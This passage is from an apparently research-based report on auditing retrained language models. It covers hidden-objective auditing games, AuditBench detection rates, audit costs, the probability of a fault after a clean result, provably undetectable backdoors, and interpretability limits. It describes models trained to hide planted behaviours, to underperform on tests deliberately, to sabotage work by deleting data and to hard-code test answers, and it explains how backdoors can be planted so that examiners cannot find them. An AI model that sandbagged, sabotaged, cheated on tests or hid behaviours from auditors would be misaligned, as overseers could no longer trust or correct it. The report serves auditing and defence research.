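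*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on automated investigations, reports that three of the four teams in the game succeeded. According to *Diff Mining*, not every team succeeded even with tens of researcher-hours.

### How much the training data helped

The teams could use behavioural tests, tools for looking inside the model, and searches of its training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successful teams' results largely to samples of the training data, and reports that the team without the data failed. One failure is weak evidence, since teams also differ in skill. But even the investigators who looked inside the model relied on its training data indirectly, because the sparse autoencoder in the original game had been trained on the artificial documents.

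Sheshadri and colleagues tried a standard autoencoder on the public copy, one that had never processed those documents. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model showed planted habits, such as quoting a country's population for no reason, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It also responded to chemistry and other technical text, so its meaning was not obvious. The team already knew the answer when they picked out this feature, and they used prompts from the model's own training set. They say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know.

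Questioning could also work in the original game if the investigator found the right form of question. When Marks's team had the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4 per cent of the continuations revealed something about the biases. At that rate, 25 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one revealing answer. Making the model write the user's next message worked in 1.2 per cent of attempts, so the same chance would take about 250. Both tricks almost always failed on the copy after its concealment training. The published example of the third-person trick also starts by mentioning chocolate in recipes, so whoever wrote it already knew one of the biases.

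Automated investigators provide a better test of what each tool contributes, because researchers can repeat the same investigation many times with different tools. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) played the same game. Tools for looking inside the model and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to winning. An assessor who has the old and new models but no training data should therefore not expect to succeed three times out of four. Even without that data, Diff Mining's vote found tokens related to about a third of the 52 beliefs, so she would have some evidence to start from.

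The agent won 13 per cent of the time and tended to stick with an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Pooling should have helped more if the attempts were independent and somebody could always recognise the right answer. At 13 per cent each, four attempts have a 43 per cent chance of including at least one success, and ten have a 75 per cent chance. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling step discarded some correct answers.

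### A harder game and an easier one

In two other games, investigators had to sort several models into faulty and harmless ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used two models that deliberately underperformed on tests and three harmless ones with distracting quirks. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used three models that sabotaged work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and two that didn't.

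| Game | Task | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Find one model's hidden aim | 3 of 4 teams succeeded | Tens of researcher-hours |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | Classify 5 models without training them | 1 of 5 correct | Up to 160 person-hours |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | Classify the same 5, with training allowed | 2 of 5 correct | Up to 80 more person-hours |
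| Treutlein and colleagues | Classify 5 models with an agent's help | 5 of 5 correct | Within 2 hours |

Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average, so Taylor's investigators did worse than chance in both phases. The main difference between the two games is that Taylor's organisers built their models to defeat the investigators, whereas the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and some stated their intentions outright. Models are not trained to hide the ordinary side effects of retraining either, which is encouraging. But most side effects are milder than the saboteurs' blatant faults, such as deleting a colleague's files.

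### Whether looking inside beats asking questions

Games with human players are slow to organise, and nobody can play the same one twice. AuditBench replaces the players with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its 56 target models were all made from one Llama model with 70 billion weights, and they cover 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and inventing citations. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to admit it.

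The agent investigates one target until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output. It then makes up to ten predictions, and succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with a helper model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
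| User messages written by the target, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Answers whose first words the agent dictates, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only require querying the model, although some hosted services don't accept raw text or let users write the start of the model's reply. Without the helper, the agent did no better with these techniques than with plain conversation, because it seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

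Whether looking inside the model worked better than plain questioning depended on how the researchers had trained the target. They planted each behaviour by training on either 40,000 invented documents that describe the model behaving that way, or 3,000 example conversations that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To teach concealment, they used either good examples alone or a stronger method called KTO, which also marks confessions as wrong answers. The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, a logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles (language models that describe another model's activations in words).

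| How the behaviour was planted | How concealment was taught | White-box tools, on average, against plain questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Conversations | Good examples | About 34% for both |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Averaged over all four rows, the gains and losses almost cancel out. This poor result is partly due to honesty steering, which did 13 points worse than using no tool. Without it, the other four white-box tools average about three points better than plain questioning, still far behind the best black-box tools.

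Some behaviours were exceptions. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In the easiest version of this model, plain questioning found the behaviour in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found it in eight, because the tool listed features for AI governance and so gave the agent a subject to ask about. Activation oracles raised the count to 14, but two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped with it, but having the target write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 for another. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent compared how the target treated them with how it treated people from other companies.

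Sometimes a tool also produced the right evidence, but the agent didn't understand it. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also wasted time on false confessions, because a model steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have.

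None of AuditBench's white-box tools compare the target with its earlier version, so these rates are for reverse-engineering a single model, not for model diffing. An assessor who has both versions could do better, for example by discarding any oddity that the old model shares. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their agent may have reported quirks that were already in the original Llama. The introspection adapter, which depends on a known base model, reached 59 per cent on the same targets, but AuditBench now reports 58 per cent for its best questioning tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

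### The same behaviour, planted differently

The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest of the four kinds of target and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool beat plain questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points. How a behaviour got into the model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of tool.

One explanation would be that some training methods produce a weaker behaviour, which is harder to find by any method. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by adjusting the amount of training until models of the same family showed the behaviour about equally often. They used small models with about a billion weights and three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They planted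 each behaviour in seven ways and examined the models with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the related Jacobian lens. In the main experiments, they applied all four methods to differences between a model and its ancestor, so the results are directly relevant to diffing.

The results still varied widely between models that behaved alike. One of the seven training methods imitates cases where an unwanted behaviour comes from a developer's own data. The researchers took the stage of the original training in which the model learns to prefer some answers to others, altered part of its data to favour the behaviour, and ran that stage again. These models were often harder to interpret than models fine-tuned afterwards. Models that had learned the behaviour by copying another model's answers were generally much harder still. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful signal that Szablewski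 and colleagues left them out of the main results.

Published detection rates don't give an assessor the chance of finding a fault in a future update, and are best used to compare tools on the same models. Most of the rates come from narrow fine-tuning, which leaves an unusually clear trace, whereas in an ordinary update the causes of a change are mixed in with everything else. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which uses models trained on medical questions, also finds that measures of how realistic a planted-behaviour model is correlate with how well auditing methods do on it, though it does not establish that one causes the other. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

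### Computing time

Brecker's interviewees complained in 2022 that assessment tools were too expensive. Computing is no longer the main expense for feature lists on small models. Each figure below is for a single training run, on one graphics processor unless the table lists more. The A100 and H100 are Nvidia data-centre chips, and the 3090 is a consumer card.

| What the run produces | Model examined | Time | Source |
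|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A language model | About 24 hours, A100 | *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* |
| Sparse autoencoder | An image model | About 12 hours, two 3090s | *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* |
| Crosscoder for two versions | Stages of one model's pre-training | About 6 hours, A100 | *Crosscoding Through Time* |
| Crosscoder for three versions | Stages of one model's pre-training | About 12 hours, A100 | *Crosscoding Through Time* |
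| Crosscoder for two versions | 1 to 2 billion weights | 10 hours, A100 | Minder and colleagues |
| Crosscoder across layers | GPT-2 Small | 12 hours, H100 | *fmxcoders* |
| Crosscoder across layers | 410 million weights | 16 hours, H100 | *fmxcoders* |
| Crosscoder across layers | 1.4 billion weights | 30 hours, H100 | *fmxcoders* |
| Crosscoder across layers | 2 billion weights | 42 hours, H100 | *fmxcoders* |

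The method can also be applied to image models, as in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that autoencoders for several layers can take days to train. In *fmxcoders* (2026), going from a model with 410 million weights to one with 2 billion, about five times as many, multiplied the training time by 2.6. Those runs describe many layers of one model together, so they don't show how long it takes to compare two versions.

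One comparison takes 38 GPU-hours for a model of 1 to 2 billion weights, based on figures from Minder and colleagues. Training takes 10 of those hours, recording the activations takes 8 for each of the two models, Latent Scaling takes 6, and collecting the texts on which each feature is most active takes another 6. Minder and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion weights would take 150 to 200 per cent more, or 95 to 114 GPU-hours.

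A research team uses much more GPU time than this because it has to try out designs and settings. The experiments in *fmxcoders* took about 1,500 GPU-hours, and those in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), on a related kind of feature list, took 1,000 to 1,200, excluding exploratory runs. An assessor who applies an established recipe avoids most of that, but she will still need several runs with different seeds to find out which features are stable. Training five crosscoders for the same pair of models would take 126 GPU-hours.

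All of these models are small. Published timings for feature lists on the largest commercial models are hard to find, and extrapolating from the table is unreliable because a larger model may also need a longer list and more text.

### A year of updates

Suppose a company retrains a language model with 2 billion weights, and an assessor compares every new version with the previous one. Each comparison takes 38 GPU-hours. Two games provide rough estimates of the labour. The saboteur game took one person up to two hours, which is the estimate here for a quick check. The game about underperformance allowed 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 per model, which is the estimate for a full investigation. The table assumes prices of $3 per GPU-hour and $100 per hour of an expert's time, chosen only for the arithmetic.

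| Retraining | Assessments a year | GPU-hours | Person-hours, quick to full | Total cost, quick to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12 | 456 | 24 to 576 | $3,800 to $59,000 |
| Weekly | 52 | 1,976 | 104 to 2,496 | $16,000 to $256,000 |
| Daily | 365 | 13,870 | 730 to 17,520 | $115,000 to $1.8 million |

In a full investigation, labour costs $4,800 per update and computing $114. Even if a GPU-hour cost ten times the assumed price, labour would still cost about four times as much as computing. Fully investigating every daily update would take about ten people working full time, at 1,700 hours a year each.

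A company that uses its model for important decisions can afford a monthly investigation, but most companies can't afford a full one every day. A full investigation can also reach the wrong answer. Taylor's investigators spent a comparable amount of time per model and classified only two of five correctly. The quick check is cheap at any of these rates, but the evidence for it comes from faults that were severe and not concealed.

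The table leaves out the time needed to set up the tools and prepare test cases. Taylor's investigators had extra time for this before the clock started. It also leaves out the further training that control models require. A small classifier may need much less computing and have far fewer behaviours to check, but there are no person-hour figures for classifiers from a comparable game.

### When the system changes before the analysis ends

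More processors can't remove all of the delay, because some steps have to wait for others. The crosscoder can't train until both models' activations exist, and Latent Scaling needs the finished crosscoder. Even with enough processors to run everything else in parallel, these three steps take 8, 10 and 6 hours for the 2-billion-weight model, a total of 24 hours before anyone can look at the features. If the company retrains every day, the next version is ready about when the list of features is. For an 8-billion-weight model, the same steps would take two and a half to three days unless the assessor splits each one across several processors.

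People are slower, and four investigators sharing 240 hours of work need a week and a half. At 48 hours per model, a team of four could just about keep up with weekly updates, because it would finish each model in a day and a half. One person working alone needs more than a week per model and falls about a working day behind with every update. After half a year, that person is reporting on versions that the company replaced more than a month ago.

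A system that learns during operation has no finished versions, so the assessor has to copy its weights at some moment and study the copy while the original keeps learning from new cases. If she finds a fault in the copy, she can easily check whether the live system still has it by running the same test cases. But her analysis can't cover anything the system has learned since she copied it, and that learning may affect the next applicant or patient.

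Frequent comparisons can miss gradual change. Suppose the retailer's ranking tool learns every night, and its rejection rate for people with gaps in their employment rises by 0.1 percentage points each time. The difference from the previous day is always too small to distinguish from chance, but after a month the rate has risen by 3 points. An assessor should therefore also compare the current copy with a fixed earlier one, ideally the version that passed the last full assessment.

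She could cut the yearly cost to roughly the monthly figure by examining only every fourth weekly update. But a fault that arrives just after one assessment would then stay in use for about four weeks before the next one begins, plus the time the analysis takes.

### Whether agents make it affordable

If people are the main cost, using agents to investigate should lower it, and Anthropic developed its auditing agents partly because human audits take so much researcher time. The 25,000 tokens an agent writes in an AuditBench run would cost about 13 cents at an assumed price of $5 per million, so 16 runs would cost about $2. The full cost is higher because the agent also has to read everything its tools return, and someone has to run the target model. Sheshadri and colleagues, who tested 13 sets of tools on 56 models 16 times each, for a total of 11,648 runs, describe the runs as too expensive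 to repeat for every decision about a tool's design. Published dollar figures for a complete investigation are hard to find.

Checking what the agents report is the larger expense. An assessor who receives ten predictions from AuditBench's agent doesn't know which, if any, is right. If she needs half an hour to test each prediction on both versions of a model, all ten take five hours. For a system retrained daily, that adds up to 1,825 hours a year, or about one full-time job. A full human investigation of every update would take almost ten times as long.

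The agents also miss a lot. With its best tool, AuditBench's agent failed in 42 per cent of runs. In the saboteur game, the agent alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs, and a person caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. The agent had nearly always described the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised about 2,100 conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audits still need a person. A better way of combining the notes might have caught all three saboteurs, so this failure looks easier to fix than a failure to find the evidence at all.

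Another agent, which Anthropic built for broad searches, found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which somebody then has to read. A different agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has already named, and in 88 per cent of runs its tests could tell models with the behaviour from models without it. This second agent would suit an assessor who has found a fault in one version of a model and wants to check every later version for it.

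These rates will probably improve. Anthropic's agents date from 2025, Haiku 4.5 had only modest ability as an investigator, and Sheshadri's team expect that more capable agents may need less help from purpose-built tools. Agents that only ask questions also need no feature list, and many can work in parallel, so they could finish within hours of an update. They are the only investigators in these studies that could plausibly keep up with a system that changes every day.

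## What can be concluded when nothing is found

An agent that checks every update will often report that it found nothing. The assessor then has to decide how much this lowers the chance that something is there.

Suppose 10 per cent of updates carry a serious hidden change. An investigation catches 60 per cent of these, but it also raises an alarm about 20 per cent of the other updates. (All three figures are invented for the arithmetic.) For 1,000 updates, the results would be:

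| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious hidden change | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No serious change | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Of the 760 updates with a clean result, 40 carry a serious change (5.3 per cent). Of the 240 with an alarm, 60 do (25 per cent), so three in four alarms are false. A clean result roughly halves the assessor's original 10 per cent probability of a serious change.

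In general, if p is the share of updates with a serious change, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(change, given a clean result) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With p at 10 per cent and f at 20 per cent, the answer moves with the detection rate like this:

| Detection rate | Chance of a serious change after a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
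| 40% | 7.7% | 18.2% |
| 60% | 5.3% | 25.0% |
| 80% | 2.7% | 30.8% |
| 95% | 0.7% | 34.5% |

At a detection rate of 20 per cent, the investigation provides no evidence, because alarms are equally common with and without a serious change. Reducing false alarms makes a clean result only slightly more reassuring. If the false-alarm rate fell from 20 to 5 per cent while detection stayed at 60, the chance of a serious change after an alarm would rise from 25 to 57 per cent, but the chance after a clean result would only fall from 5.3 to 4.5 per cent.

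The conclusion also depends heavily on how common serious changes are to begin with. If half of all updates carried one, a clean result would still leave a 33 per cent chance of a serious change. If only 1 per cent did, the chance would fall to 0.5 per cent. A company can't easily work out the rate for its own updates, because it can count only the hidden changes that somebody eventually found.

### Why a measured detection rate may not apply

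The 60 per cent in the example is close to the best rate agents achieved on AuditBench, but an assessor can't simply put that rate into the formula. Researchers plant behaviours they can describe beforehand, whereas ordinary retraining may have side effects of a kind nobody has thought of.

Mixing general data into narrow fine-tuning weakens the trace it leaves, but *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that other artefacts may remain. Even a realistic-looking model with a planted behaviour may therefore be easier to investigate than a real update.

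AuditBench provides even less evidence about false alarms. Every target had a planted fault, so its success rates don't measure how often an agent would flag a harmless model. The intended changes in an ordinary update could also set off false alarms.

On the other hand, the AuditBench models were trained to conceal their faults, which may make them harder to investigate than a routine update. The true detection rate could therefore be higher or lower than the measured one. If it were 30 per cent instead of 60, a clean result would leave an 8.9 per cent chance of a serious change.

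An assessor with the developer's cooperation can measure a more relevant detection rate by planting known changes in copies of the actual update, mixed in with the real retraining data. A small trial gives only a rough estimate, though. If she plants ten changes and the investigators find six, the true rate could plausibly be from 26 to 88 per cent. The chance that the update contains a serious change despite a clean result would then be between about 2 and 9 per cent, and this estimate applies only to changes like the ones she planted.

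Behavioural tests with random queries avoid part of this problem. If 30,000 random queries reveal no fault, the assessor can put an upper limit on how often users will meet one, provided she would recognise it. Reading a model's features gives her no comparable limit, because she can't draw a random sample of possible hidden changes.

### Changes that no efficient examiner can find

Some deliberate changes would stay hidden however much the tools improved. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key alter an application very slightly so that the model approves it. The bank tests the model on its own cases and finds nothing wrong.

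Goldwasser and colleagues prove two theorems about such backdoors. Both concern efficient examiners, whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. That includes any examiner with a realistic budget.

The theorem about examiners who can only query a model applies to every kind of model. Like much of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ, even if they can query both. An assessor who compared the two models case by case would therefore count no negative flips.

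The theorem about examiners with full access is stronger but covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer and randomly chosen features, an efficient examiner can't tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof for one kind assumes that certain lattice problems, which newer forms of encryption also rely on, are hard to solve. The proof for the other assumes the same about a statistical problem called sparse PCA. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept, since developers usually train all the layers of a network instead of leaving some random.

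A trainer can also make a backdoor of the query-only kind survive further training. If the old model already contained one, the new model could have it too, and a comparison of the two versions would show no difference. (Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor that nobody has found, but only if the examiner knows roughly how large the secret alterations are.)

The proofs cover only changes that a trainer deliberately designs around a secret key, so they don't imply that accidental changes are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from the weaknesses that arise naturally in training, which anyone might discover and exploit. Accidental changes may still be hard to find. The proofs do rule out using a clean result as proof that whoever trained the model was honest.

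*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker with less control, who can influence the model only through the labels of its training examples. The attack works only if the model can learn a secret trigger rule from those examples, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by the same training procedure.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggering examples, the attacked models applied a simple rule to new sequences with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. With a much harder rule, the attacked models and the defenders both did no better than guessing, although the models had memorised most of their training examples.

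The proof applies to a defender who has labelled examples of the trigger. An assessor with a clean result has no such examples and may not know that there is a trigger to look for, so the proof is of limited help to her. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples from the attacked model with an existing search tool. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight pieces of text, though the defender often needed more examples, and most runs failed with ten pieces. The search also required knowing the response the attacker had planted.

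### Several explanations for one network

Several incompatible explanations of the same network can pass the same tests, a problem researchers call non-identifiability. So when investigators find nothing, they cannot rule out a hidden mechanism just by showing that their explanation of the behaviour they observed passes its tests.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has six parts:

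- Part 1 copies the second input.
- Parts 2 and 3 each copy the first input.
- Parts 4 and 5 each give 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they match.
- Part 6 always gives 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts give 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, and so do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals the second input.

One investigator might explain this with part 1 alone, and say that the network copies the second input. Another might use parts 2 and 4, and say that the network checks whether the inputs differ and then works out the second from the first. For inputs of 1 and 0, parts 2 and 4 both give 1, which makes an even number of 1s, so the answer is 0, which is correct. Both explanations match the network on all four possible pairs of inputs, but they share no parts. Removing parts one at a time doesn't show which explanation is right, because removing any one of parts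 1, 2 and 4 spoils the network's output.

Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Barez and colleagues point out that several mechanisms can each fit the observed causes and effects of one behaviour, partly because researchers choose how detailed the description is. They leave open whether a network should have one correct explanation or several.

An assessor may stop looking too early if a harmless explanation passes every test. Suppose the ranking tool seems to reject incomplete application forms, but it rejects people with gaps in their employment, who left the employment sections blank. If every form in her test set fits both explanations, she can't tell which is right. Once she has thought of the second explanation, she can test it with complete applications that mention a gap. In the six-part network, no test case can distinguish the competing explanations.

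Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders add another source of doubt, because investigators study the features of these substitutes instead of the model's own computation. Two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so a substitute may lack a mechanism that the model has. In an example from Barez and colleagues, researchers who find no "deception circuit" in the substitute can conclude only that they didn't find one there. Even the better crosscoder for Gemma left out much of what chat training had changed.

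One way to check a substitute is to make the same change inside it and inside the model. If replacing the value of one feature changes both outputs in the same way, the substitute is more likely to reflect what the model does. But this only tests the features on the list, so it can't reveal features missing from it.

### How hard a complete search is

Testing every possible explanation of a network's behaviour is impractical even for small networks. One kind of explanation is a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself. In a network with 50 neurons, about 10¹⁵ combinations of neurons could be the circuit, and a computer testing a million a second would need about 36 years to try them all. Each extra neuron doubles the time.

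Cleverer methods avoid trying every combination, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many versions of the problem remain hard. Finding a circuit below a given size is NP-hard, even if it only has to match the network on a single input. No known method solves every case in a time that stays practical as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Requiring the circuit to match on every possible input makes the problem harder still. The problem also remains hard for shallower networks, and when a circuit close to the smallest is acceptable. An earlier paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, challenges the common idea that being able to observe and alter everything in a network provides a shortcut to understanding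 it.

These proofs concern the worst case in a basic type of network that also forms part of most language models. A trained network could have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They also say their results "should not paralyze" attempts to interpret networks, because some less ambitious searches are feasible.

How much easier these searches are depends on what "minimal" means. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades, which their six-part network illustrates:

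| Grade | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the explanation | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or combination of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No explanation with fewer parts exists | Part 1 |

For a network with 1,000 parts, reaching the first grade takes roughly ten tests, while reaching the second may take about a million. A circuit described as "minimal" in a report could be any of the four grades, and if it is quasi-minimal, most of its parts may not matter.

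The hardness results are less of an obstacle when the assessor has a short list of suspect features. Ten features have only 1,024 combinations, so she can remove each combination in turn and check whether a decision changes. Her conclusion then covers every combination of those ten features on the cases she tried, but not the million other features.

Hadad and colleagues also use verification software, which can prove that a property holds for every input in a region, such as all slightly altered versions of a photograph. On image models, they found circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the full network's throughout such a region. Tiny changes to the input were enough to break circuits chosen by testing samples.

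Their method runs the circuit and the network side by side on the same input. An assessor could in principle do the same with an old and a new classifier, and prove that they give nearly the same scores throughout a region of inputs she specifies. That proof wouldn't depend on an estimated detection rate, but it would apply only to that region. Extending the method to a large language model would be a much bigger task.

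### Whether partial understanding does more harm than good

Sceptics argue that partial understanding can be worse than admitted ignorance, because it makes people overconfident. Barez and colleagues say that many behaviours have no explanation yet, and that translating a network's computation into human concepts loses information, though nobody can measure how much without already understanding what was lost. They add that tools that work on familiar inputs may fail on unfamiliar ones, and that a capable model might learn to represent things in ways the tools can't read.

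A more basic doubt is whether a readable explanation always exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. But they acknowledge that the field's success depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

Suppose a manager believes that an investigation catches 95 per cent of serious changes when it catches only 30 per cent. With the other figures from the first example, she will think a clean result leaves a 0.7 per cent chance of a serious change, when the true chance is 8.9 per cent. If this false confidence leads her to cancel the usual behavioural tests, the investigation may have made the release more dangerous.

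Defenders of these methods reply that an assessor needs warning signs, not a complete account of the model. In the first example, following up the 240 alarms would find 60 of the 100 serious changes while leaving three-quarters of the updates unexamined. One follow-up in four would find a serious change, compared with one in ten if she picked updates at random. Internal methods can also reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. Barez and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used activations to detect sleeper agents that standard behavioural tests had missed. Those faults were also planted, so the doubts about transfer still apply.

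Combining methods should make a clean result more reliable. If each method had the rates in the first example and their errors were independent, two clean results would lower the chance of a serious change to 2.7 per cent, and three to 1.4 per cent. But each added method would also raise the chance of a false alarm, and with three methods, 49 per cent of harmless updates would set off at least one.

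Independence is hard to achieve, however. Suppose no method can distinguish half of the serious changes from harmless updates, while every method always catches the other half. Each method still detects 60 per cent of serious changes, because it raises an alarm by chance on about a fifth of the undetectable ones. One clean result lowers the probability of a serious change to 5.3 per cent, and further clean results do not lower it any more. Two crosscoders trained on the same layer are likely to miss many of the same changes. An assessor would do better to combine methods that fail for different reasons, such as a crosscoder, a comparison of logits and a set of behavioural tests aimed at the requirement.

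Barez and colleagues recommend using internal methods as one layer of protection among several. They also see a cost in demanding complete understanding before release, since this could delay useful systems for little gain in safety. The two positions disagree less about what an assessor should do than about what she may write afterwards:

| Claim in an assessment | Sceptical view | Defence |
|---|---|---|
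| "The new model does this, and we confirmed it on fresh cases" | Allowed | Allowed |
| "We looked for these kinds of change with these methods and found none" | Allowed, as a record of the search | Allowed, as evidence |
| "A serious hidden change is now less likely" | Only with a detection rate measured on comparable changes | Allowed, with the assumed rates stated |
| "The retraining introduced no harmful change" | Not allowed | Not allowed |

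The sceptics are more convincing about the third claim, because a clean result is very weak evidence if the method flags real changes barely more often than it raises false alarms. The defence is more convincing about alarms, because an assessor can test a specific suspicion on both versions of the model without knowing how often the method works. For the ranking tool, the assessor might write that she found no new penalty for employment gaps, that her methods had detected six of ten changes planted in copies of the same update, and that they could not rule out deliberate tampering by whoever trained the model.

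## Records and controls that make reverse-engineering less necessary

Developers already know, or could easily record, much of what an assessor tries to infer from a retrained model. They can also retrain the model in a way that makes the result easier to check. These measures don't reveal everything the model learned, but they leave the assessor with far less to reverse-engineer.

### Keeping the old model

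The cheapest measure is to keep an exact copy of the old model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 2 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes, so a year of daily versions fits on a single large hard drive. The copy should include the tokenizer, the standing instructions, any filters and the version of the software that ran the model. The developer should also save a few hundred inputs with the logits they produced. If the restored model gives the same logits for those inputs, apart from rounding differences, the assessor knows it is the right model.

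Copies of the model saved during retraining, called checkpoints, help show when a behaviour appeared. Suppose the developer saved 64 of them and the last one has a fault that the old model lacks. The assessor tests the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six tests are enough to place the fault's appearance between two neighbouring checkpoints, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. She can then look at the data used between those checkpoints, though earlier data may also have contributed.

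Privacy law limits how long a company can keep this material. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that process personal data, warns that a model's weights may retain information about individuals. A company may therefore have to encrypt an archived model, restrict access to it and eventually delete it. The developer should consider the assessor's needs when setting the deletion date.

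The same chapter compares two ways to retrain. Updating the old model with new data is quicker, but the model may lose abilities it had. Training from scratch on old and new data avoids biases that build up over many updates, but takes more computation. It can also make it harder for an assessor to compare the old and new models, because two networks that started from different random weights may differ almost everywhere inside, even if they behave alike.

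### Training records and how to check them

A useful record lists the data and their sources, the order in which the model trained on them, the settings and the random seed. If the model learned from rewards, the record should also include its answers, the score each one received and the exact version of whatever did the scoring. Such a record gives the assessor a list of possible causes of a change, but doesn't show which one is responsible. Sometimes it doesn't even point to a possible cause, as with the model that learned to prefer cats from sequences of numbers.

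Records can also be wrong, through carelessness or on purpose. An assessor has several ways to check them:

- **Fingerprints.** During the retraining, the developer computes a checksum for every data file and checkpoint and deposits the list with an outside party. Matching checksums later prove that nobody has altered the files since, but not that the developer trained on them.
- **Replay.** The assessor picks stretches of the training at random, starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded data with the recorded settings and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently, so she needs a few repeat runs to learn how close a match to expect.
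- **Loss on the listed data.** A model usually has a lower loss on text it trained on than on similar text it has never processed. If the loss on the listed documents isn't lower, the list may be false.
- **Comparison with the model.** If a vote on the logits brings up a subject that appears nowhere in the records, the assessor has a specific question to put to the developer.

Replay is the strongest of these checks, but replaying only a sample can miss false stretches. If one stretch in ten is false, 30 random stretches have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one stretch in 1,000 is false, the chance is 3 per cent, and a dishonest developer might need to falsify only one. Replaying every stretch takes as much computation as the retraining did. The last checkpoint must also match the model in use, or the developer could have trained it further without recording it.

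### Changing one ingredient at a time

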